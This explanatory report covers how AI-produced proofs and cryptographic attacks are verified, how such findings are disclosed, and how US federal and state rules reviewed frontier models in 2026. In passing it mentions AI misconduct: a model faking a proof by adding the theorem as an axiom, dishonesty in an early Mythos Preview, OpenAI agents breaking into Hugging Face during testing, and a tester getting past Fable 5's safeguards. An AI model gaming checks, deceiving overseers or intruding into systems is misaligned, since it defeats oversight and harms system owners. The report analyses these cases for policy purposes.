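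| Step | What allows it |
|---|---|
| 1. *a* = 2*k* + 1 | *a* is odd |
| 2. *b* = 2*m* + 1 | *b* is odd |
| 3. *a* + *b* = (2*k* + 1) + (2*m* + 1) | Steps 1 and 2 |
| 4. *a* + *b* = 2*k* + 2*m* + 2 | Rules for reordering a sum |
| 5. *a* + *b* = 2(*k* + *m* + 1) | Rule for taking out a common factor |
| 6. *a* + *b* is even | It is twice a whole number |

The checker tests each line against the rules. If the model had written 2*k* + 2*m* + 1 in step 4, that line would not follow from step 3, and the checker would reject the proof. In the terms used for Mars samples, the capture rate is 1, because the checker tests every line, and its sensitivity to an invalid step is very close to 1.

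People still have to trust the checker. Programmers have found and fixed bugs in the kernels of proof assistants, including Lean's, and a model that tries millions of proofs might hit on another by accident. Inspectors can reduce this risk by running the proof through a second, independently written checker. They should run these checks in containment, because a Lean file can include programs that run while Lean processes it. They should also read the list of axioms, the statements that the proof assumes, because a model could "prove" a theorem by adding it as an axiom.

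Making sure that the formal statement means what people think it means is harder. In Lean, the natural numbers (0, 1, 2 and so on) don't include negative numbers, so subtracting 5 from 3 gives 0. Suppose a bank wants a proof that its program never lets an account fall below zero. If the model defines balances as natural numbers, the proof will be valid but worthless, because an overdrawn account would show zero. The checker can't catch this, since every step is correct. Somebody has to read the statement and all the definitions behind it, but not the proof, which may be a thousand times longer.

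### The 3SUM and shortest-paths results

The 3SUM problem is to decide whether any three numbers in a list of *n* numbers add up to zero. The textbook method takes about *n*² steps, so doubling the list quadruples the work. The all-pairs shortest paths problem is to find the shortest route between every two towns on a map of *n* towns. The textbook method for this takes about *n*³ steps. After decades of work had barely improved on either method, computer scientists adopted the hypotheses that no method could lower these exponents.

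Much other research depended on the two hypotheses. For many other problems, researchers showed that a much faster method would also speed up 3SUM or shortest paths, and took this as evidence that the other problems were hard too.

*Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP* (Alman and Vassilevska Williams, 2026) refuted both hypotheses by lowering the exponent for 3SUM from 2 to 1.9992 and the exponent for APSP from 3 to 2.9995. For a list of a billion numbers, the new 3SUM exponent saves less than 2% of the steps, and the method's large overheads would make it slower in practice. Even without overheads, halving the work would take a list of about 10³⁷⁶ numbers, and the visible universe contains only about 10⁸⁰ atoms.

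The result matters because researchers can also use the arguments that linked 3SUM and shortest paths to other problems to solve some of those problems faster. They now have theoretically faster methods for tasks such as comparing the structures of RNA molecules. For some other problems, such as deciding whether any three of *n* points lie on a line, nobody has a faster method yet, but there is now one less reason to think they are hard.

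An internal Anthropic model found the method in a single session, producing 16 million tokens (fragments of words) with no human input. An Anthropic employee had asked it to verify and improve some cryptographic constructions that depend on a related problem being hard. Instead, the model found a faster way to solve that problem.

Anthropic shared the method with Alman and Vassilevska Williams in September under a confidentiality agreement. They were well placed to judge it because each had already co-written a paper on constructions of this kind. After they finished their own paper, Anthropic used an internal model to write Lean proofs of its main results and of all the earlier theorems those results depend on. The Lean proofs cover 3SUM and shortest paths for whole-number inputs. Readers have to rely on ordinary mathematical review for several further results, including the versions for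 arbitrary real numbers.

### What human rewriting adds

A Lean proof shows that a theorem is true but may not help readers understand why. Alman and Vassilevska Williams had tried similar approaches without success, so they could explain what made this one work. Fast methods for multiplying two tables of numbers normally calculate every entry in the answer. The new method calculates only the required entries and skips the intermediate steps needed only for the others. Alman and Vassilevska Williams also replaced one of the model's arguments with published ones, so specialists had less new material to check. They left out slightly faster methods that were much more complicated.

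Their paper also explains what the discovery does not affect, including several well-known problems that still seem hard. A researcher whose work assumed one of the refuted hypotheses needs this information and couldn't easily get it from the Lean files.

Most importantly for an inspector, the paper states in ordinary mathematical language what its authors believe they have proved, so other people can compare the formal statement with it. This matters because a theorem about running time depends on the definitions of a computer and a step. If the definitions let the computer multiply numbers of any length in one step, the theorem would be much easier to prove and would reveal little about real machines. Anthropic has published the Lean files, so a sceptic can read the definitions.

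The rewriting was not fully independent, because the authors used Claude to help with the writing and check details. This matters mainly for the parts of the paper that Lean did not check, where the same model might miss a mistake twice.

### Correct and still dangerous

A proof checker cannot detect whether a theorem is harmful. *Lean-QuantumAlg* (2026), a framework in which AI agents write quantum algorithms together with formal proofs, includes theorems about breaking two widely used forms of cryptography. One is RSA-2048, which encrypts and signs data using keys 2,048 bits long. The RSA-2048 theorem guarantees that, under stated conditions on the key, a quantum program finds the key's secret factors at least 99% of the time. The theorem is harmless for now only because nobody has a quantum computer large enough to run the program.

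HAWK is a digital signature scheme, which lets the recipient of a file confirm who signed it and that nobody has changed it since. It was a candidate for a US standard that would resist quantum computers, and it had survived two years of expert review. According to Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026), Claude Mythos Preview and one researcher, who was not an expert in this branch of cryptography, needed about 60 hours and $100,000 of computing to find an attack that effectively halves the strength of HAWK's keys. The attack runs on ordinary computers. For the smallest version of HAWK, it cuts the computation needed for a break by a factor of about 67 million, and The Hacker News (2026) puts the expected running time at under four hours on one large server. The larger versions remain impractical to break.

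The HAWK attack was easy to check because anyone can choose a random key and see whether the program recovers it. In the same project, Mythos Preview took a week to find a faster attack on a weakened version of AES, the most widely used cipher of its kind. That attack is too slow to run in practice, and two researchers needed nearly a month to become confident that it was correct. Practical attacks may therefore be the easiest to verify, but the program run to verify one is also the program a criminal would want. If a developer releases outputs as soon as they pass a check, working attacks could be among the first released.

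The harm a correct attack does depends on who still uses the system. Kovacs (2026), in *Google DeepMind's AI Agents Make 1024-Bit RSA Keys Cheaper to Attack*, reports that the agents, working with cryptographers, cut the cost of forging signatures made with these old, short keys and found a cheaper way to factor the keys themselves. Keys of 2,048 bits or more remain secure. The US standards agency, NIST, stopped allowing federal agencies to sign with 1024-bit keys after 2013, so anyone still using them has had years to switch to longer ones. Holding the findings back would have given those users more time to switch, but it would not have given them a better fix.

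HAWK was still under review, so it had no users to protect. The cryptographer Matthew Green, quoted by Willison (2026), argued that there could be no better time for AI to become good at breaking codes, because so many new schemes are awaiting a decision. If an attack is found during review, the designers lose their scheme, but if it is found ten years later, it might expose everyone who had adopted the scheme.

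### Telling the owner first

In *coordinated disclosure*, the person who finds a flaw tells the system's owner privately, allows time for a repair, and then publishes. Anthropic follows this practice for the software flaws that Mythos Preview and its other models find. Project Glasswing extended the idea to Mythos Preview itself by giving defenders early access to it.

The arrangement suits software because the maintainer can write a patch and users can install it, although users of abandoned software may never get one.

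Anthropic told HAWK's designers about its finding in June and published it on 28 July, at the same time as the news went to NIST's public mailing list. It also gave advance copies to the US government and industry partners. Doubling the key size would have restored HAWK's original strength but removed much of its appeal. Birch (2026) reports in *AI and Crypto, Friends and Foes* that the designers confirmed the finding and withdrew HAWK. PostQuantum.com dates the withdrawal to the day after publication. Anthropic released the full paper and working code, which was reasonable because HAWK protected nobody's data.

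On 16 November Anthropic consulted several outside cryptographers about a more delicate result, its findings on lattices, the mathematical structures behind some of the new standards meant to resist quantum computers. Two weeks later the Cryptography Incident Review Group (CIRG) concluded in its *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) that the new attack would need a large quantum computer and vastly more computation than the best earlier attacks, which are already far from practical. It recommended that everyone keep moving to the new standards. CIRG has 21 members, and *What AI Cannot Solve* (2026) lists advising on disclosure as one of the group's aims.

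It also asked AI companies to report which systems had resisted their models and how much effort they had spent on each. This would be very useful because, if a company publishes only its successful attacks, outsiders can't tell whether another cipher withstood a thousand hours of attempts or was never attacked.

Tangermann (2026) reports in *Rumors of an Apocalyptic Cryptography Vulnerability at a Top AI Lab* that an Anthropic engineer shared a link to CIRG's unpublished statement over the last weekend of November. By Monday, people were speculating that a company had broken RSA-2048, and Germany's cybersecurity agency was reviewing the claims. The lattice result was much less serious than a break of RSA-2048. But the rumours may have had another source, because the public soon learned of a different discovery.

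### When the repair takes years

On 5 December Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI announced that their researchers, while testing unreleased models, had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies had reported the weaknesses to the US government and consulted it on what to disclose and when. They consider them no immediate threat to the public, and NIST's new standards are unaffected. They did not name the affected systems and are withholding their methods and the exact dates of discovery.

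| Finding | Who heard before the public | Time before publication | What stayed private afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software flaws found by Claude | The software's maintainers | Until a patch or a fixed deadline | Full technical details, generally for some weeks after a patch |
| Faster 3SUM method | Alman and Vassilevska Williams | Five weeks at most | None of the main result |
| HAWK attack | HAWK's designers, the US government, industry partners | Four to eight weeks | None of the attack |
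| Lattice results | Several cryptographers | Two weeks | None of the main attack |
| Weaknesses announced on 5 December | The US government | No date set | Methods, affected systems, dates of discovery |

The December case is hard to handle through coordinated disclosure because no single owner can patch the internet's cryptography. Banks, hospitals, governments and device makers have to replace it themselves. American and British authorities want this done by the start of 2031, according to ABC News' *AI models from Anthropic, OpenAI find weaknesses* (2026). Anthropic and OpenAI had also planned to spend several years replacing it in their own systems, but now aim to finish in the first half of 2027.

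Secrecy protects people much better during a short repair than a long one. Suppose somebody else would rediscover a weakness once every two years on average. The chance of rediscovery within *t* years is then 1 − e^(−*t*/2), which is about 6% for a 45-day hold and 86% for a four-year one. The rate is invented, and it may be too low, because two companies found weaknesses separately within months.

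Even so, there is a good argument for announcing that a weakness exists while withholding the method. People can switch to the new standards without knowing how the old systems fail, so publishing the method would help attackers more than defenders. The announcement gives everyone a reason to switch quickly. It also gives rival researchers a reason to look for the weakness, but they already had a reason to look. Birch noted in October that OpenAI's list of 376 AI-produced mathematics papers conspicuously included no cryptography.

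Switching to a new encryption scheme protects only future messages. The National Security Agency (NSA), the US code-breaking and code-protecting agency, has warned that adversaries are already storing encrypted data to read later, according to ABC News. A message recorded in 2026 will stay exposed to anyone who learns the code-breaking method, even if its sender switches in 2027. The method could therefore remain dangerous for as long as the recorded secrets matter. Digital signatures are easier to protect, because a forgery is useless once nobody accepts the old scheme.

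The secrecy has drawbacks for the people it is meant to protect. The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always Existed* (2026) points out that owners of bitcoin, which relies on a common form of cryptography, can't tell whether the weaknesses affect it. Official statements have also been mixed. On 2 December the NSA called the discoveries "a significant threat to cryptographic systems protecting sensitive information", while three agencies, including the NSA, said in a joint statement that they had found no immediate and widespread threat.

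Outsiders can't yet verify the findings either, though the companies could let them do so without publishing the method. If an attack is practical to run, an independent cryptographer could create a new key and ask the company to break it. If it isn't, a few cryptographers could read the proof under a confidentiality agreement, as Alman and Vassilevska Williams did. These reviewers should include people outside the US government, because the NSA's job includes reading other countries' communications, which gives it a reason to want some weaknesses to survive. However, the NSA has urged everyone to replace the affected systems, which suggests that it is putting defence first in this case.

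### Which outputs need a second decision

For a proof, the reviewer can ask whether anyone's security depends on the theorem being false. For a typical theorem about prime numbers, the answer is no, so the developer can release the proof to human readers without a separate review of harm once a checker has accepted it and a mathematician has confirmed that the formal statement expresses the intended theorem. This doesn't cover using the proof to train another model, because a correct proof can still carry traits of the model that wrote it.

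The 3SUM result is a borderline case. It refuted a hypothesis that some theoretical constructions depended on, but the developer could release it safely because the speed-up is far too small to break anything in use. Somebody had to work that out, and the employee's request would have been a poor guide, since it was for stronger cryptography. The reviewer therefore has to judge the model's output, whatever the task was.

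Any attack on a real or proposed security system needs the second decision, even if the attack is easy to verify. The reviewer has to find out who uses the system, who can repair it and how long the repair will take. The answers supported full publication for HAWK, and they support withholding the methods behind the December announcement.

Programs usually need a second decision too, because a proof about a program covers only the properties in its specification. A model could write a program that provably sorts any list correctly but also sends the list to a stranger. The developer could also require a proof that the program sends nothing, but such proofs cover only the kinds of harm that somebody thought to rule out. Datasets, molecular designs and policy advice seldom have a formal specification, so a reviewer has to judge whether they are right and whether they are safe.

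An output judged harmless can also become dangerous later. The quantum attack on RSA-2048 will become usable if somebody builds a large enough quantum computer, and by then nobody will be able to withdraw the published result. Before releasing such a result, a reviewer should compare the time until that computer might exist with the time people need to replace RSA.

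## The American review of new models in 2026

The person who decides whether a model's output is too dangerous to publish usually works for the company that built the model. In the United States at the end of 2026, that company also decided when to release the model. Federal officials could ask for a delay, but Congress had not given them a general power to block a release. In June, however, they had used an export law to force Anthropic to withdraw two models.

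### What the executive order says

President Donald Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June 2026. He had rejected an earlier version in May, saying he did not want to get in the way of the American lead over China. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that the final version gave the government less time to review each model than some people in the industry had expected.

The order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), directs several agencies to build a classified test of models' hacking skills. After consulting other officials, the director of the NSA decides whether a model is skilled enough to count as a "covered frontier model". The developer can give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to "trusted partners". The developer and the government together choose these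 partners, who are meant to use the model to protect critical infrastructure, much as Anthropic's partners did in Project Glasswing.

The 30 days are a maximum, and they end when the partners get the model, which may be weeks before the public does. Under the order, the developer supplies only access to the model, not training data, internal test results or anything the model has produced. However, companies taking part may face questions about how they built and tested the model, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

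The order's test covers only hacking, so a model that could help someone design a toxin but was poor at breaking into computers would not count as a covered model. The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation partly fills this gap. Tom's Hardware reports that the center also tests models for biological and chemical weapons risks. By May 2026 it had testing agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI and had updated older ones with Anthropic and OpenAI, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026).

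The order states that it does not authorise any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement", so a developer can decline the review, or go through it, get an alarming result and release the model anyway. The order also does not specify what should happen if the testers find something dangerous. Apollo's Interagency Committee had written down what would follow from each possible test result, even though NASA held a veto on the committee.

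The Congressional Research Service warns that the review will have gaps if major developers do not take part, the definition of a covered model is too narrow, or the testers run out of time. Thirty days is probably enough to measure hacking skill, because a strong model will show it in a few well-chosen tasks. A review that short is less suited to finding misbehaviour as rare as the dishonesty in early versions of Mythos Preview.

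### How the government stopped two models anyway

At 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June, ten days after Trump signed the order, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department telling it to cut off every foreign national, including its own foreign employees, from Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic had no reliable way to sort its users by nationality, so it shut off both models for everyone. *Complaint* (2026), filed by Protect Democracy, a nonprofit suing for records of the government's AI reviews, says the company had ninety minutes to comply.

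Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, explains the probable legal basis, which the government did not publish. Under American export law, giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States counts as exporting it to that person's home country. The Commerce Department can impose a licence requirement on one company by letter, without public consultation, and had already done this to block sales of advanced chips to China. It had never used export law to control access to an AI model.

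It is unclear whether the law extends that far. A model's weights fit the definition of technology best, but they stay on Anthropic's servers when customers use the model, so a control on weights would mainly affect the company's foreign staff. Export rules have not traditionally covered foreigners who use American software over the internet. The House passed a bill in January to extend the rules to remote access, which suggests many members thought the existing law did not cover it.

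The two sides also disagreed about the danger. David Sacks, formerly the White House's lead adviser on AI, said that a trusted company had got past Fable 5's safeguards in a way that could make a cyberweapon work, and that Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Anthropic replied that the test had exposed only a few minor software flaws, which the government already knew about and other public models could also find. Anthropic's reply is a version of Zubrin's argument about Martian meteorites. An independent tester could have checked the claim about other models by giving them the same task, but the government had published no standard by which the result could have settled the dispute.

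The Commerce Department lifted the controls on 30 June. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, wrote that officials had spent two weeks working with Anthropic to ensure the model's "alignment" with American interests, according to Fortune (2026). Outsiders could not tell from this what had changed or what another company would have to do in the same position. CEPA, a think tank that studies Europe and the United States, argues that the shutdown was meant to stop attackers but mostly hurt the people defending computer systems, who lost the models without warning.

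OpenAI had a milder experience. It had planned to release GPT-5.6 to everyone, but at the government's request it released the model only to a small group of partners on 26 June. Chief executive Sam Altman told staff that this arrangement was "not our preferred long term model", according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026). The administration approved a broad launch on 8 July.

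The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that no developer can freely refuse such a request after seeing what happened to Anthropic. The think tank often opposes Trump, but the sequence of events supports much of its case. However, a source told Axios that OpenAI had been working with the administration on the release since before Anthropic's shutdown, so fear of the same treatment cannot explain all of its cooperation. That fear may still explain why OpenAI accepted a limited launch it did not want. The government delayed GPT-5.6 by 12 days, although the order gave it no power to block the model.

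### A framework that outsiders can't read

Officials finished the voluntary framework by their 1 August deadline, then declined to publish it. In mid-October, Conner (2026) was still asking in *The Many Open Questions* which models the framework covered and who had read it.

Protect Democracy's *Memorandum of Points and Authorities in Support of Plaintiff’s Motion* (2026) collects what reporters learned from unnamed sources about the terms of the review framework. The framework applies to closed models, whose weights the developer keeps private, if their abilities could threaten national security. During the 30-day review, the model stays in a high-security environment that logs every use, and the developer's own employees face limits on using it. Officials from several parts of the administration test the model.

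If these reports are right, the review would quarantine a model for thirty times as long as Anthropic quarantined Mythos Preview, but it may start too late to protect the developer's own computers. Anthropic's staff began using Mythos Preview on 24 February, and its partners got the model on 7 April. A review starting 30 days before the partners got it would have begun on 8 March, after 12 days of internal use. Keeping employees away from a model also has a drawback, because Anthropic discovered Mythos Preview's worst behaviour by watching its staff use it for real work.

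The framework reportedly leaves out open models altogether. That is hard to justify on safety grounds, because nobody can recall open weights after release.

The White House argues that parts of the evaluation have to stay secret and that tests related to national security could contain classified information, according to TechRadar. This argument supports hiding the test questions, because a developer that knew them could train a model to do well, or deliberately badly, on those tasks. It gives little reason to hide who can become a trusted partner or what kind of result would lead officials to ask for a delay. The order classifies only the benchmark. A White House official acknowledged that other material was unclassified, but told Axios "that doesn’t mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone."

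On 7 August Protect Democracy asked four federal agencies for the framework's text, its legal basis and the names of the companies taking part. It sued on 1 September. Two weeks later, in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*, Marcus (2026) described the first response, which was 132 pages with almost everything blacked out. The readable text showed little except that two senior White House technology officials had taken part in the discussions.

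The White House showed the framework to selected companies. Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, points out that these were the big companies and that developers of open models were largely left out. A small company that hopes to build a covered model can't plan for a month's delay, or for limits on its own staff, if it doesn't know the terms. The secrecy also makes it hard to tell whether officials treat companies equally.

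In September the American government also asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold their newest models from the British government's AI Security Institute, which tests models for dangerous abilities. The administration wanted to secure American systems before sharing the models with partners, according to Deccan Chronicle's *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026). The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026), citing a Telegraph report, says the administration had reversed the request by 11 October.

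The original request was partly reasonable, because each extra tester is another place from which a model could leak. But a second team with different methods can catch hazards that the first one misses. If each team had an 80% chance of finding a hazard and their misses were independent, the chance of missing it would fall from 20% with one team to 4% with two. The real benefit would be smaller, since testers in the two countries probably miss some of the same hazards.

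### What three states require

State laws, unlike the federal framework, are public. California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework explaining how they manage catastrophic risks, report critical safety incidents within 15 days and protect whistleblowers. New York's RAISE Act will apply from 1 January 2027 to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. The Paypers reports in *New York RAISE Act* (2026) that these developers will also have to publish frameworks and report incidents within 72 hours, with fines of up to $1 million for a first violation.

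Illinois's SB 315 also takes effect at the start of 2027. *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), by the law firm Morrison Foerster, describes it as the first state law to require annual independent audits of large developers, which begin in 2028. At the end of 2026, only California's law was in force, and no state yet required annual independent audits.

California's SB 53, as enacted in 2025, also covers developers' internal use of their own models. Large developers must send the state's Office of Emergency Services, normally every three months, a summary of any assessment they make of catastrophic risk from that use. The federal review has no equivalent requirement because its timing depends on a planned release.

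In July 2026, within weeks of Trump's order, OpenAI's AI agents broke into the model-sharing platform Hugging Face, as Protect Democracy recounts in its lawsuit. The models were still in internal testing, so a review timed to their launch would probably have come too late.

California's reports might not have prevented such an incident either. In a quarterly summary, the developer reports what it already believes about its models, and the state cannot order it to stop using one based on that summary. A reporting deadline also does not help when the developer has not noticed an incident, such as the one in January 2026 that Anthropic missed until at least August. An independent auditor with access to the company's records might find some of these incidents, although an annual visit could come many months later.

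*Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) presents SB 53 as a way to gather evidence for later laws. Legislating too early may lock in rules that do not work, while waiting may leave people exposed to serious harm. The law therefore lets developers design their own precautions, requires them to disclose their reasoning, and gives the state some means of checking. This is a sensible first step when nobody knows which precautions work, but the developer still decides on release, and the evidence may arrive only after something has gone wrong.

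### Do the rules cover what a model produces?

All these rules concern the model or the company that runs it. If a developer keeps a powerful model for its own use but wants to publish a dataset the model wrote, the federal review window does not apply, because the developer isn't releasing the model. Under SB 53, California might receive a summary of the risks of using the model internally, but no official would see the dataset. None of the duties to publish frameworks, report incidents or hire auditors requires anyone outside the company to approve a particular result.

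| Rule or programme | What it covers | Can it stop a release? | Does it reach a separate result, such as a proof or dataset? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14409's review | Closed models with advanced hacking skills | No | No |
| GOLD EAGLE | Software flaws | No | Yes, if a company chooses to report a flaw |
| Export controls | Controlled technology | Yes, at least for some transfers to foreigners | Possibly |
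| California's SB 53 | Large developers and their models | No | No |

On 14 July, the White House launched GOLD EAGLE, a clearinghouse for software flaws, under the same executive order. It collects reports of flaws, checks them and helps decide which to repair first. A flaw found by an unreleased model could go through it before anyone published the details. But companies join voluntarily, and the White House has not named the participants. Protect Democracy adds that the programme seems to depend on a law protecting companies from lawsuits over the information they share. When the group sued, that protection was due to expire on 30 September, and the Senate had passed a bill to extend it only to 11 December.

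Export law offers the strongest legal basis for controlling a result directly. It defines technology to include information necessary for developing or using controlled items, and Rozenshtein argues that this could include a model's output if it would help someone carry out a cyberattack. The Dutch government used similar reasoning in 2012 when it made Fouchier get a licence before sending his bird-flu paper abroad. However, American export rules generally exempt information that anyone can freely read. A developer might therefore need a licence to email a dangerous method to one foreign colleague but not to post it publicly, although a safety rule should restrict public posting more tightly.

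Developers have decided for themselves when to consult others. Anthropic showed the 3SUM method to two mathematicians, and both Anthropic and OpenAI went to the government about the cryptographic weaknesses they announced in December. Those were good decisions, but neither the federal review nor SB 53 required them. A company that wanted publicity could have published immediately. Anthropic's internal-only model, which is more capable than Mythos 5, could produce results for years without triggering the federal review.

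### Who should decide

The developer has the best information, because it sees far more of a model's everyday work than government testers could in a month. It can also act within minutes, whereas an agency has to be told about a problem first. The weakness of leaving the decision to the developer, as with Anthropic's one-day hold, is that the developer loses money while it waits.

On 10 June Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for "mandatory testing by a qualified third party", according to Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington’s Missing AI Safety Playbook*. He also wanted the government to have the power to block models if the tests showed unacceptable risks, with protection against favouritism and arbitrary decisions. The Commerce Department's letter arrived two days later, with no published standard or public third-party report. Amodei's proposal deserves some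 weight because it would bind his own company, though large companies can also afford mandatory testing that smaller rivals can't.

Under the executive order, the NSA helps set the standard for a covered model and decides which models meet it. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that this leaves nobody outside the agency able to catch its mistakes. The paper proposes that federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, assess the models, while federal agencies keep the final decision. These centres already have secure buildings and technical staff. They also take no money from the developers they would assess, whereas IBBIS, a private gatekeeper, depends on Microsoft's endowment.

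The research centres would be less independent of the government because they work under contract to the Defense Department, which has been in a legal fight with Anthropic since February. As assessors, they could still catch a technical error by the NSA, but might find it harder to contradict a decision that senior officials badly wanted. Publishing their findings, with the dangerous details removed, would make such pressure easier to see.

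*A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026), a proposal from November, would have the government define hazard levels for AI models and the safeguards each level requires. It bases these levels on the biosafety levels for laboratories and a similar scale for nuclear facilities. Federal agencies would publish the AI levels within six months, covering weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control. Government examiners would work inside the leading companies and check the safeguards while the models were being built.

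Carter and Butchello's scheme for biological models leaves a developer free to choose the lower of two plausible risk levels for itself. A common scale would prevent this. Permanent examiners would also see internal use, which the 30-day review may miss. The comparison with pathogens is imperfect, because a known virus behaves much the same in every laboratory, while a model can become more dangerous when someone gives it new tools or retrains it. Examiners would need to regrade a model after such changes. They could also start a poorly understood model at the highest level, as microbiologists do with a deadly unknown pathogen.

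The framework describes no point at which an examiner approves or refuses a launch. It proposes liability for companies that knowingly conceal serious risks in military AI, but this may not prevent honest mistakes. Lawmakers who adopted the plan would still have to decide whether an examiner's objection delays a release or is only recorded.

Opponents of mandatory approval expect it to be slow. If five companies each finished a new model every two months and each review took 30 days, the government would have two or three models under review at any time. That seems manageable if it hires enough skilled people. Otherwise a queue will form, and companies will wait longer than the law intended. A rule that lets a model go ahead when the deadline passes would prevent this, but it would reward developers for answering the testers' questions slowly. The law could pause the review period until the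 developer replied.

Political misuse is the more serious objection. The Center for American Progress imagines a president giving his own party early access to a new model before an election, or approving one company's model while holding back a competitor's. There is no evidence that either has happened. But Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, publicly celebrated the June action against Anthropic, and officials reportedly had no plans to restrict other models with similar hacking capabilities. Even if the action was justified, Anthropic had good reason to doubt that it was being treated the same as its competitors.

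This objection applies at least as strongly to the arrangement of late 2026 as to a licensing law. Officials had already stopped one company and delayed another without published criteria. The Center for American Progress wants Congress to let the executive branch restrict a model temporarily, but only with public disclosure, court review and possibly a congressional override. A judge can't easily assess whether a model is dangerous, but can check whether officials applied the same written test to two companies, provided that the test existed before they acted.

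The same law could also cover results from models that stay inside the company, which the November framework does not mention. Examiners already working there could ask to see any result that affects a security system or a pathogen before it leaves the company. They would need outside help to judge many of these results, since few people understand both encryption and protein design. The reviews would also need a deadline so that a harmless proof was not held up for months.
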